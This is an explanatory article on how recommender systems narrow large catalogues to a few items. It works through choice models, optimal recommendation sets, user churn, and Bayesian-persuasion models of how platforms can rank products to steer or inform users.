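# Manipulation and information in recommender systems that choose which few options a user sees

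## What happens when a system picks the few options a user sees?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection, called the catalogue, and shows them to a particular person. The items may be films, songs, news stories, shoes or social media posts. The items on the screen at one time make up the recommendation set, which researchers also call a "slate" or "menu". *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) names two uses for such systems: helping people cope with more information than they can handle, and helping sellers raise sales and draw attention to less popular items. These aims often coincide, but the item that earns the seller most may not be the one the user would enjoy most.

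Jugovac and Jannach (2017) point out in *Interacting with Recommenders* that in many working systems, users can do little except pick from the items displayed, and the system estimates their tastes from their behaviour. A click is therefore both the user's decision and the evidence the system uses to make its next selection.

### From catalogue to screen

A service with a very large catalogue cannot run its most accurate model on every item each time someone opens the app. Engineers therefore use a series of models, each slower and more accurate than the last, and each passing on fewer items. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) gives typical figures for industrial systems. The first stage, retrieval, selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items. A lightweight scoring model cuts these to hundreds. A heavier model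 then scores and ranks the remaining items, using more detailed data about the user and each item. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds.

Many services add a last stage called reranking. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe how the video app Kuaishou uses it to narrow several tens to hundreds of candidates to a list of usually fewer than ten. Unlike ordinary scoring, reranking rates the list as a whole. One model proposes complete lists. A second predicts the views, likes and clicks that each list would bring, multiplies each prediction by a weight that engineers set by hand, and adds up the results. The user sees the list with the highest total. The service then logs the user's response, and Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding or Manipulation* that this log supplies the training data for improving every stage.

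The For You feed on the social network X is an example. PPC Land (January 2026) reported that X had released the feed's source code. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the network, and a single model ranks them all.

Most of the selection happens in the first stage, retrieval, which the user doesn't see. If retrieval takes a few thousand items from a billion, fewer than one in a hundred thousand gets through. Later stages can't restore an item they never received, so anything retrieval drops is gone for that visit. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this limit the recall ceiling. Commercial aims also affect retrieval. In the production system behind *OneTrans-V2*, the main retrieval channel looked for items likely to bring clicks and orders, while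 separate channels promoted discovery or advertising. The new design merges the channels into one model with an adjustable setting that lets operators favour one business objective over another without retraining.

Some companies have tried to replace the whole sequence with one generative model, which writes out the identifiers of the items to show as a language model writes words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a week-long test on Kuaishou's feeds, which have 400 million daily users. On the main feed, the model's own lists kept people in the app 0.01% longer than the existing pipeline did, in effect a tie. When a second model chose among its candidates, the gain rose to 0.54%. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this best version the generative model had become a retrieval stage again. It also finds that such models are commonly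 used for retrieval, typically passing a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker. The engineering is changing quickly, but these systems still have to narrow a large catalogue to about ten items before a user sees any of it.

### Choice, belief and preference

A choice is what the user does, such as clicking, buying, or watching a film to the end. A belief is what the user takes to be true of an item, such as that a film is funny or that a pair of boots will last. A preference is how much the user values an item once they know its features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) likewise treats preferences as a person's comparative evaluations, separate from questions of fact.

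In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed this proposal. It would suit recommender systems poorly, because if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it is hard even to state the worry that a display has changed what someone picks without changing what they value.

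A woman opens a streaming service and clicks the Danish thriller at the top of the screen. Perhaps she loves Danish thrillers and would have searched for this one anyway, in which case the click reflects her preference. Perhaps she knows nothing about the film and assumes the service put it first because it would suit her, in which case a new belief produced the click. Or perhaps she doesn't especially like thrillers or think well of this one, and clicked it because it was the first thing she reached, though she would have enjoyed a comedy four rows down more. In that case the layout changed her choice without changing her preferences or beliefs. The log records only the user, title and time, so all three cases look the same in it.

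Films she does not click raise the same difficulty. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) observe in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* that a person may skip a film because she is unsure whether it is good, or because she knows she dislikes that kind of film. A recommendation could help in the first case but would waste her time in the second. Ratings don't distinguish the two cases, because people rate films they have already seen. In the model the paper uses, a person picks the item with the highest expected value given her beliefs, and a recommendation works by changing those beliefs. So a recommendation can predict her taste correctly and still be worthless, if she would have watched the film anyway.

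### A formula for choosing among the options shown

Researchers often describe choice from a recommendation set with a simple rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in 1959. Each item has a positive score, and the chance of picking an item is its score divided by the sum of the scores of everything shown:

P(i) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over all items j in the recommendation set)

Suppose a service shows films A, B and C, with scores of 4, 2 and 2. The scores add up to 8, so A gets 4/8 of the choices and the other two get 2/8 each. If the service leaves out A, the remaining scores add up to 4, so B and C get 2/4 each.

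| Recommendation set | A (score 4) | B (score 2) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B and C only | not shown | 50% | 50% |

B's share has doubled, although nobody likes B any more than before. An analyst who saw only the click rates might report that interest in B had surged. The ratio of B's share to C's hasn't changed, because the rule keeps it fixed whatever else is on the screen. People sometimes break this rule, for example when a poor third option makes one of the other two look better, but it is a useful starting point.

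The calculation assumes that the user always picks something. To allow for people who close the app, we can give leaving its own score. If that score is 2, the full set yields 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and leaving. Without A, the three remaining outcomes get a third each, so hiding the favourite makes people more likely to leave as well as more likely to pick B or C.

A film's score does not show why viewers choose it. Suppose A's score rises from 4 to 6, so that the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%. The shares are the same whether viewers heard that A is good, the service moved it to the top of the screen, or viewers developed a taste for that sort of film.

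### Attention, and five routes to a different choice

The formula also assumes that the user weighs every item on the screen, but often she does not. The items a person weighs before choosing form the consideration set. It may include items outside the recommendation set, such as a film a friend mentioned, and omit recommended ones, such as everything below the second row. According to *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022), the consideration set stays small because people can hold only so many options in mind and because finding out what is available takes effort.

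Aridor and colleagues assume that showing someone an item is enough to make her consider it. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (Cheung, Lin and Sheu, 2026) drops that assumption and uses two probabilities: the chance that the user considers the displayed item, and the chance that, if she does, it replaces whatever she would otherwise have considered. Suppose she would otherwise consider only film X, and the service displays film Y. She considers Y 60% of the time, and in half of those cases Y replaces X. She therefore considers X alone 40% of the time, Y alone 30% of the time, and both together 30% of the time. Even if she always prefers X to Y, she will watch Y 30% of the time, because in those cases she doesn't consider X.

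That is one way for selection to alter a choice. The literature contains five:

1. Exposure brings an item to the attention of someone who would otherwise not have considered it.
2. Steering by position makes some items easier to reach than others, without changing what the user believes about them.
3. Information changes beliefs, when the user treats a recommendation or a high rank as a sign that the item is good.
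4. Comparison among the items shown makes one of them look better or worse because of its neighbours.
5. Change of taste over time alters what the user values, so that the effect outlasts the display that caused it.

A film's position can affect a user's choice in several ways at once. A film in the top position gets attention, is easy to reach, and may also look like the service's best guess.

### Why clicks alone cannot separate the routes

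Choices can fail to reveal preferences even when the data contain no noise. Cheung and colleagues state a result already familiar to economists who study attention, that any pattern of choices is compatible with any preferences if the analyst knows nothing about what people considered. For example, the earlier shares of 50%, 25% and 25% could come from a user who considers only one film each evening: A on half of all evenings, B on a quarter and C on a quarter. She picks the only film she has in mind, so her choices would match those shares even if C were her favourite and A the film she liked least. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) likewise observes that if a person never considers two options together, her choices give no information about which she prefers.

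Beliefs cause a similar problem even when attention is perfect. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. But a purely selfish proposer will also offer half if he expects lower offers to be rejected often enough. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two kinds of preference with three sets of expectations. Four of the six offer an even split, including both selfish and fair proposers. Similarly, a recommender's click log doesn't separate what viewers prefer from what they think a top ranking means.

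Zhu and colleagues argue that this undermines click rate, the usual measure of success. A rising click rate may mean that the system has become better at identifying what users want or better at exploiting the limits of their judgement, and the rate alone does not show which.

Treating clicks as preferences also causes practical problems. The training data that Chen and colleagues study records one next item per user. A common training step rewards the model for proposing that item and penalises the other candidates it proposed, as though the user had turned them down. The user might well have picked many of them. On a dataset of office products, this training made the first ten results more accurate, but it also pushed out 22% of the items that users did choose next and that the earlier model had placed in its top 500.

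An analyst may still be able to tell the routes apart, but needs something besides clicks. Manski recommends asking people what they expect. Aridor and colleagues did this on the film site MovieLens, where users predicted how they would rate films they had not seen and said how sure they were. Experimenters can also vary the display at random. Assumptions about attention help too, if the analyst is willing to make them. For example, Cheung and colleagues assume that people would choose a certain item whenever they considered it. They show that if a service often displays the item and people still rarely choose it, the display cannot often have led them to consider it.

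### Why some selection is unavoidable

A system with a large catalogue cannot show people everything and let them decide, because looking through it all would take too long. At five seconds a title, a viewer would need almost fourteen hours to look through ten thousand films. A billion products at one second each would take over thirty years.

Even a complete list in a fixed order acts as a selection if the user attends only to the first few results, a habit that Cheung and colleagues give as an example. An alphabetical list favours titles that begin with A, and a feed with the newest posts first favours people who post often. A random draw from a billion items favours none of them, but it would almost never show anyone something they wanted. A search box lets the user start by entering a query, but it still returns a ranked page.

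Any display of options affects what the user chooses, so that effect alone is not grounds for complaint. A charge of manipulation requires a baseline, which is how the user's choices or preferences would have developed without that recommender, and an account of how manipulating differs from informing. Both are disputed. Meanwhile, a designer has about ten places to fill and must decide which items would serve the user best.

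## Which small set would serve the user best?

Showing the items with the highest estimated value to the user often gives a poor set. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proposed rating the set as a whole by the value the user can expect from picking the item she likes best. They also proved that the set with the highest rating is the best question a system could ask about her tastes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, gave the full theory, which also covers users who make mistakes and systems that have no probabilities to work with.

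### Why the best items can make a poor set

The model gives each user a utility function, which assigns every item a number for how much she values it. She can tell what the items on the screen are worth to her, but the system can't, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each utility function she might have. When she chooses something, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, raising the probability of the utility functions that made her choice likely and lowering the others.

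Suppose a service has three items and two types of user, who are equally common.

| Item | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An item's expected utility is its value averaged over the probabilities. If the service has room for one item, it should show c. If it has room for two, it should show a and b and leave out c, because every user then finds something worth 10. Sorting by expected utility would instead put c first, followed by a or b, which tie. If the service shows c and a, type 1 takes a and gets 10, type 2 takes c and gets 6, and the average is 8.

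Viappiani and Boutilier call the value of a set S its expected utility of selection, or EUS:

EUS(S) = sum over items x in S of (chance that the user picks x) × (expected utility of x, given that she picked it)

For c and a, this is 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 10 = 8. The condition "given that she picked it" matters because a is worth 5 to a random user but 10 to the users who choose it. Sorting by expected utility would be right only if people picked from the screen at random. In that case, c and a would give 5.5 on average, while a and b would give only 5.

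The same thing happens in a laptop example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from earlier research. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. Two middling laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering both raises that only to 0.6. A fast laptop with a poor battery and a slow one with an excellent battery have an expected utility of 0.525 each, but offering both raises that to 1.

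The best sets in these examples are varied, although nothing in the definition rewards variety. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to people using only one or a few of the items they see. Suppose a viewer wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time, and will watch one of the ten films on offer. Films in the wrong genre are worth nothing to her that evening. The values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so they vary a great deal, and the service can't tell in advance which films are good.

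If the service picks the ten films with the highest total expected value, it will show ten romances, since each romance is more likely to be in the genre she wants. The best film on the screen is then worth 2.05 to her on average, compared with 2.37 if the service shows seven romances and three action films. The last three romances add little because she already has seven to choose from, whereas three action films give her something to watch on evenings when she doesn't want a romance.

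The best mix depends on how the values vary. If they are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a few films are enough to get close to the maximum, and the best split is about six to four. Peng and colleagues also find cases where the best set gives the most space to the category a user is least likely to want. They compare this to grocery stores, which give far more space to ice cream than to milk although customers buy milk more often.

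### The best set is also the best question

Any recommendation set can double as a question, namely which of these items the user likes most. Once she answers, the system can update its probabilities and make a better recommendation. The value of a set as a question is its expected posterior utility, or EPU:

EPU(S) = sum over items x in S of (chance that the user picks x) × (highest expected utility of any item in the catalogue, given that she picked x)

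The expected value of information is the improvement over recommending something straight away. It equals EPU(S) minus the expected utility of the best single item under the current probabilities.

In the example, suppose the service asks the user to choose between c and a. If she picks a, she is type 1, and the service recommends a. If she picks c, she is type 2, and it recommends b. Either way she gets an option worth 10. Without asking, the service could do no better than c, which is worth 6, so the value of information is 4. The pair c and a is worth only 8 as a recommendation, but it is as good a question as the pair a and b.

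Viappiani and Boutilier proved in three steps that the best recommendation set of a given size is also the best question of that size, if the system looks only one step ahead and the user always picks the item she values most. Under these conditions, the designer doesn't have to choose between screens that teach the system more about the user (exploration) and screens that please her more now (exploitation).

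1. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation. After the user picks an item, the system can always recommend that same item, and it may find a better one.
2. From any question, the system can build a recommendation set that is worth at least as much. For each possible answer, it notes the item it would recommend next, and it then shows all those items together. Under the original question, her answer settled which of these items she got. Now she picks among them herself, so she does at least as well. Applied to c and a, this step gives b and a.
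3. Suppose some question S were worth more than the best recommendation set, S\*, is worth as a question. Step 2 turns S into a recommendation set that is worth at least as much as S was. By step 1, this new set would be a better recommendation than S\*, which is impossible because S\* is the best.

If T(S) stands for the set built in step 2, the contradiction reads:

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S\*) ≥ EUS(S\*)

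The reverse does not hold, because the pair c and a in the example is one of the best questions but not one of the best recommendations.

The result also saves computation. To rate a set as a question, a system must search the whole catalogue for the best item to recommend after each possible answer, but to rate it as a recommendation, the system needs only the values of the items in the set. The best question also consists of real items, so the system never has to ask people about products that don't exist.

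*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equivalence to tune designs by asking people to compare them, for example to find the settings that make an animated fire look most real. In its tests, questions with four options led to a good design in fewer rounds than questions with two.

### When users pick the wrong item

Viappiani and Boutilier also consider users who misclick or misjudge. In their simplest model, the user picks each inferior item on the screen with the same small probability. If she errs 10% of the time, the pair a and b is worth 9, both as a recommendation and as a question. The pair c and a is worth 7.5 as a recommendation and 9 as a question.

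The theorem still holds in this version, except that the best set may have fewer items than the screen can fit. If users err 40% of the time, showing a and b together is worth 6, the same as showing c alone. If they err more often than that, the service should show only c.

In a more realistic version, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is Luce's rule again, with each item's score set to e^(γu), where u is its utility and γ measures how accurately the user chooses. If two items differ in utility by z, she picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)), so her expected loss is:

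z / (1 + e^(γz))

The further apart two items are in value, the more the user loses by choosing the worse one, but the less often she does so. Her expected loss for a pair is therefore at most about 0.28/γ, which occurs when she errs about 22% of the time. For ten items the limit is about 1.1/γ.

Under this rule, the best recommendation set may not be the best question, but it falls short by no more than that limit. The loss is often smaller. When γ was 10, it averaged about a third of the limit across pairs of apartments from a student rental database.

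Users' mistakes also limit how many items are worth showing. In a simulation with the same apartments and error-prone users, the value of the set peaked at eight items and then slowly declined, because each extra apartment was another one that users could choose by mistake.

### Where the probabilities come from

The prior over a user's preferences usually comes from the behaviour of earlier users (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*). A new service has none, so *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model instead. The model reasons about how a user would trade off attributes such as price and size, and turns its answer into a prior, which the system updates as it observes real choices. This helped, but only for a service's first users. On most datasets, a prior based only on a description of the task did almost as well as one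 that also used information about the person, so the language model helped mainly by supplying general information about what people weigh in such a choice.

If the prior gives some type of user a probability of zero, nothing she chooses will ever raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Offering a and b gives some protection against a poor estimate, since the pair is worth 10 whatever the balance between type 1 and type 2, but it would not help a third type whom the designers never thought of.

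A system can also choose a set without probabilities, using only a list of the utility functions the user might have and trying to limit the worst case. The user's regret is the value to her of the best item in the catalogue minus the value of what she gets. The minimax-regret rule picks the set whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, showing only c leaves either type with a regret of 4, while showing only a could leave the user with a regret of 10. Showing both a and b leaves no regret for either type.

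Viappiani and Boutilier prove the same theorem for this rule, with nearly the same proof. The set with the smallest worst-case regret is also the question that leaves the smallest worst-case regret after a follow-up recommendation. In their example, five items differ on two features, and the system doesn't know how the user weighs one against the other. The best single item has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The best pair doesn't include that item. Its two items have worst-case regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 alone but only 0.07 together, because each suits the users whom the other would disappoint.

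However, the rule has no natural way to handle mistakes. It treats every answer as certain, so one wrong click can permanently rule out the user's true preferences.

### Finding the set in a large catalogue

A reranking stage that picks ten items from a hundred candidates has more than 17 trillion possible sets to choose from. A greedy method avoids checking them all. It starts with the item that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds whichever item raises the value of the set most. Picking all ten items this way takes 955 evaluations.

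This works reasonably well because extra items bring diminishing returns. In the example, c adds 6 to an empty screen, 3 to a screen that already has a, and nothing to a screen that has both a and b. Mathematicians call a measure with this property submodular. In symbols, whenever the set Q contains the set S, and x is an item outside Q:

EUS(S with x) − EUS(S) ≥ EUS(Q with x) − EUS(Q)

When users choose accurately, the greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible value for a set of k items. This guarantee is 75% for two items and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 63%. In the example, the greedy method takes c first and then a or b, for a value of 8 out of 10. If c were worth just over 5 to everyone, the method would still take it first and end up with barely more than 7.5, so the guarantee for pairs cannot be improved.

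Viappiani and Boutilier also turn step 2 of their proof into a search method they call query iteration. The system starts with any set, replaces each item with the best follow-up to it, and repeats until the set stops changing. Starting from c and a, it reaches a and b in one step. In other cases it can stop at a poor set.

Very large catalogues need further shortcuts, since a million items make about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues let the items' attributes vary continuously, as if any product could exist. Their program adjusts these imaginary products step by step to make the question more valuable, then replaces each with the nearest real item.

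Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on data that included the 187 student apartments, using simulated renters with randomly drawn utility functions. When the system showed two apartments at a time, the greedy method found the renter's best one after roughly 10 to 15 choices, almost as few as an exact search needed. For sets of three, the exact search took 98 seconds per screen and the greedy method took 0.07 seconds. Showing the three apartments with the highest expected utility worked badly in the early rounds, though it later caught up with query iteration. Under the regret rule, a similar top-three list took about 50 questions to guarantee the best apartment, while the methods that rated whole sets took about 35.

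The greedy method was less reliable when the simulated users made many mistakes. On a set of 506 Boston housing records, it usually found the best item, but in a few runs it stuck with a worse one.

These simulated users followed the choice model exactly, and in the Bayesian tests the system started with the correct prior, so the results don't show how real renters would fare. They are good evidence that the methods are fast and that rating whole sets beats sorting when the model is right.

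Later papers apply these measures. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan. The program uses expected utility of selection to choose a few plans for reversing the decision, then asks the person which she prefers. After a handful of questions, it found plans that took up to 50% less effort than those from methods that ignore individual differences. The conversational recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) asks the question with the highest expected value of information, and makes a recommendation once no question is valuable enough.

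### When a disappointed user may leave

Viappiani and Boutilier's short summary of their results, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, is subtitled "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" This is true when a system asks one question and then makes one recommendation. Over a longer session, as they acknowledge in their 2020 paper, a system generally does better by planning several questions ahead, but the computation is impractical for all but trivial problems.

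Looking only one step ahead can go badly wrong if a disappointing item makes the user leave. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a service that knows how often each type of user likes each category of content, but not which type the current user is. It recommends one category at a time. If she likes the recommendation, she stays for another. If she dislikes it, she leaves. The service wants to collect as many likes as possible before that happens. In one of their examples, the two types are equally common:

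| Category | Type 1 likes it | Type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 79% | 81% | 80% |

A service that looks one step ahead will recommend category 2, since 80% is better than 52.5%. Each like then makes type 2 slightly more probable, so the service keeps recommending category 2. The average user gives about 4 likes before leaving. If the service recommended category 1 every time, the average would be about 9.6.

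This is because a user who likes each recommendation with probability p gives p/(1 − p) likes on average before she leaves, which is 19 likes at 95% but fewer than 4 at 79%. Type 1 users stay so much longer with category 1 that their likes make up for losing nearly all the other users at once. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the one-step policy can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor. They also prove that, in a broad range of cases, the best policy stops experimenting after a finite number of rounds and recommends the same category from then on.

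The policy with the higher average is much worse for type 2 users, who give 0.1 likes under it instead of 4.3. The average can rise while half of the users get almost nothing, so which set serves the user best also depends on how the designer weighs one user against another.

The conflict comes partly from showing one category at a time. If the service could show both, and each user picked the one she likes more often, the service wouldn't need to know which one that is. Type 1 would give 19 likes and type 2 would give 4.3, for an average of about 11.6, and neither type would lose out.

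### The same mathematics with a different goal

So far the system has been designed to give the user as much value as possible. Suppose instead that a platform earns a commission on c and nothing on a or b. The catalogue also contains an item d, which is worth nothing to either type. The platform can show two items and has the same information as the honest service.

| Pair shown | Average value to the user | Users who take c | Value after an honest follow-up |
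|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| c and a | 8 | 50% | 10 |
| c and d | 6 | 100% | 6 |

The platform shows c and d. Everyone takes c and gets 6, when the average could have been 10. The platform has said nothing false, and each user has chosen the better of the two items shown. The whole loss comes from leaving out a and b, and a user who doesn't know those items exist has no way to notice the loss.

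The platform could not detect the loss from its records either. Both types of user pick c, so the click rate is perfect, but the clicks don't show who prefers a and who prefers b. A later system trained only on these clicks could treat c as what everybody wants.

Real platforms often pursue a mixture of goals, like the video app whose engineers set the weights on views, likes and clicks by hand. Suppose this platform scores each pair by adding the user's value to a commission of m for each sale of c. Then a and b score 10, c and a score 8 + m/2, and c and d score 6 + m. If m is less than 4, the platform shows the pair that is best for the user. If m is more than 4, it shows the worst of the three. The compromise, c and a, never scores higher than both of the others, so a small change in a weight can take users straight from the best pair to a much worse one.

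Whether the platform has wronged the user depends on which baseline is right. She does better than if she had picked a or b blindly, and exactly as well as she would with an honest service that had room for only one item, but worse than with an honest service that had room for two.

### What the theory assumes about the user

Three assumptions matter most. One is that the system is working for the user, which does not hold in the commission example. The other two are about the user.

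The theory assumes that the user has a fixed utility function, which the screen reveals but does not change. Viappiani and Boutilier call this a methodological convenience. They acknowledge research in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct their preferences while deciding, and they think recommenders should help with that. But the value of a set is then harder to define. If seeing c every day gradually raised its value to a type 1 user from 6 to 10, showing c and d would be worth 6 by her old preferences and 10 by her new ones, and the formula for EUS gives no basis for choosing between them. Accounting for tastes that adapt to a series of recommendations requires a different model.

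The theory also assumes that she draws no conclusions from the set itself. She sees that c is worth 6 to her whether it appears beside a, beside d, or at the bottom of the page. This is plausible for a shirt whose colour and price are on the screen, but less so for a film she hasn't seen. She has to guess how good the film is, and she may take the service's decision to show it as a clue.

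## What does a user learn from what is shown first?

A high position can be evidence of an item's quality, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the service chose the order. The top position is good evidence if the service puts first whatever it expects a user to like most, and no evidence if it puts first whatever pays the highest commission. Economists study cases between these two with a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which one party decides what evidence another will see. The party that decides can benefit even if the other is perfectly rational and knows how the evidence was chosen.

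### Persuading someone who knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduce their theory with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full result.

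The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she considers each of these 60 as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts them all.

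Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor in only one way. The judge's posterior probabilities of guilt must average out to her prior:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some investigation. In the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the evidence is only just strong enough when the judge convicts, and she is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits.

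The judge gains nothing from this. She is right about the 40 people she acquits and 30 of those she convicts, or 70 out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

A recommender could use the same method. Suppose a film suits 30% of users, and people will watch it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to suit them. A service that recommends it to everyone it suits, and to three in seven of the others, will get 60% of users to watch it.

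The method works only if the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide or alter the result. If he could report anything he liked, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials as a real example, because researchers must register the design before enrolling patients. A ranking algorithm is also a rule set in advance, but it can persuade in this way only if users know the rule.

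### When the first position both steers and informs

Showing a product first can inform a shopper, as a report informs the judge, but it also pushes her towards that product by making it the easiest to buy. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) combines the two effects in one model.

A platform sells two products. The user already knows product B, which is worth θ to her, a number between 0 and 1. Product A is new to her, and is worth 1 if it fits her needs and 0 if it doesn't. The platform can tell from its data whether A fits, while she knows only the prior probability. The platform earns more on A, so it wants to sell A as often as possible. Events then run in this order:

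1. The platform sets a ranking rule, which consists of two probabilities: how often A comes first when it fits, and how often A comes first when it doesn't.
2. The user arrives and sees which product is first.
3. She looks at that product. If it is A, the reviews and description reveal whether it fits with probability r, and otherwise they leave her no wiser.
4. She either buys it or pays a search cost c to look at the second product. If the second product is A, she has the same chance of learning whether it fits. She then buys whichever she prefers.

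Some users are captives, who have too little time or patience to go past the first product, so they always buy it. The rest are searchers, who will pay c if they are sure the other product is better. The platform can't tell the two groups apart. The ratio of captives to searchers is f.

Suppose that θ is 0.5, c is 0.15, r is 0.5 and f is 0.3, so there are 300 captives for every 1,000 searchers. If a searcher sees A first and the reviews don't settle the matter, she can take A or pay 0.15 to get B. She takes A if its chance of fitting is at least:

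θ − c = 0.35

If she sees B first, she can have 0.5 without paying anything. It is worth her while to go on and look at A only if its chance of fitting is at least:

(θ(1 − r) + c) / (1 − rθ) = 0.4 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

The gap between these two thresholds is the steering effect on searchers. If a searcher thinks A has a 45% chance of fitting, she buys whichever product comes first, unless A comes first and the reviews show that it doesn't fit.

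### What users infer from a hidden rule

If users can't see the ranking rule, they have to guess it, and the platform can change the rule without changing what they conclude from the order. Suppose users take first place as a sign that an option fits them. Putting A first then wins over the captives and raises the searchers' opinion of A, whether or not it fits, so the platform will put A first for everyone. But then A's position is no evidence that it fits, and users were wrong to take it as a sign.

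The order can be informative in equilibrium only if users take first place as a bad sign. Users then think less of A when it is shown first, which cancels out the advantage of being easy to reach. The platform does equally well with either order, so it has no reason to abandon a rule that sometimes puts B first.

For example, suppose the prior probability that A fits is 0.45, and A comes first 39% of the time when it fits and 59% of the time when it doesn't. A then has a 35% chance of fitting when it comes first and a 55% chance when B comes first. Searchers who see A first and learn nothing from the reviews are indifferent. Suppose 40% of them buy A. For every 1,000 searchers, and the captives who go with them, the platform sells 1,000 units of A if A fits the searchers and 500 if it doesn't, whether A or B comes first.

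The platform sells 725 units per 1,000 searchers in this equilibrium. It would sell 1,025, counting sales to captives, if it always put A first and users drew no conclusion from that. Boleslavsky and colleagues prove that at every prior there is an equilibrium in which A always comes first, and that the platform prefers it to any other. Informative equilibria exist only when the prior is above the lower threshold, here 0.35. If the prior is at least 0.53, there are also equilibria in which B always comes first, because users would think badly of A if they saw it first.

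The platform would therefore like users to believe that the order means nothing. A norm against using personal data in rankings could help the platform, even if nobody enforced it. Users who trusted the norm would draw no conclusions from the order. The platform could then put its most profitable product first for everyone, which the norm allows.

### What the platform does with a visible rule

In the model, a rule is visible if users understand it well enough to know what first place implies. Visibility gives the platform more power, because it can decide what users infer from first place. The platform's best rule takes one of three forms, depending on the prior.

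| Prior chance that A fits | Best rule for the platform | Chance that A fits when A is first | Chance that A fits when B is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or more | Always put A first | Same as the prior | B is never first |
| About 0.16 to 0.35 | Put A first whenever it fits, and sometimes when it doesn't | 35% | 0% |
| Below about 0.16 | Put A first only when it doesn't fit, and not always then | 0% | 53% |

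When the prior is high, searchers who see A first already buy it unless the reviews rule it out, so no more of them can be persuaded to buy it.

Suppose instead that the prior is 0.25. If A always came first, all 300 captives would buy it, along with the 125 searchers who learned from the reviews that it fits, for a total of 425 sales per 1,000 searchers, or a normalised profit of about 0.43. The platform does better with what Boleslavsky and colleagues call positive sorting, which puts A first whenever it fits and about 62% of the time when it doesn't. A therefore comes first for 71% of users and fits 35% of those, which is just enough to make an undecided searcher buy it. The platform sells A to 214 captives and 482 searchers, for a normalised profit of about 0.70. As in the courtroom example, the platform includes as many bad matches as it can without losing the user's trust.

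Positive sorting works badly if the prior is 0.10. To keep A's chance of fitting at 35% when it comes first, the platform could put A first for only 29% of users, and it would lose most of the captives. The opposite rule, negative sorting, does better. It puts A first only when A doesn't fit, in about 90% of those cases. A searcher who sees A first knows it is wrong for her and goes on to B. If she sees B first, A has a 53% chance of fitting, just enough to make looking at it worthwhile. Out of 300 captives, 244 buy A, and it fits none of them. In addition, 144 searchers buy A after going past B. The normalised profit is 0.39, compared with 0.35 if A always came first.

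Negative sorting benefits the platform only because it can't tell captives from searchers. If it could, it would always show captives A first and use positive sorting for searchers.

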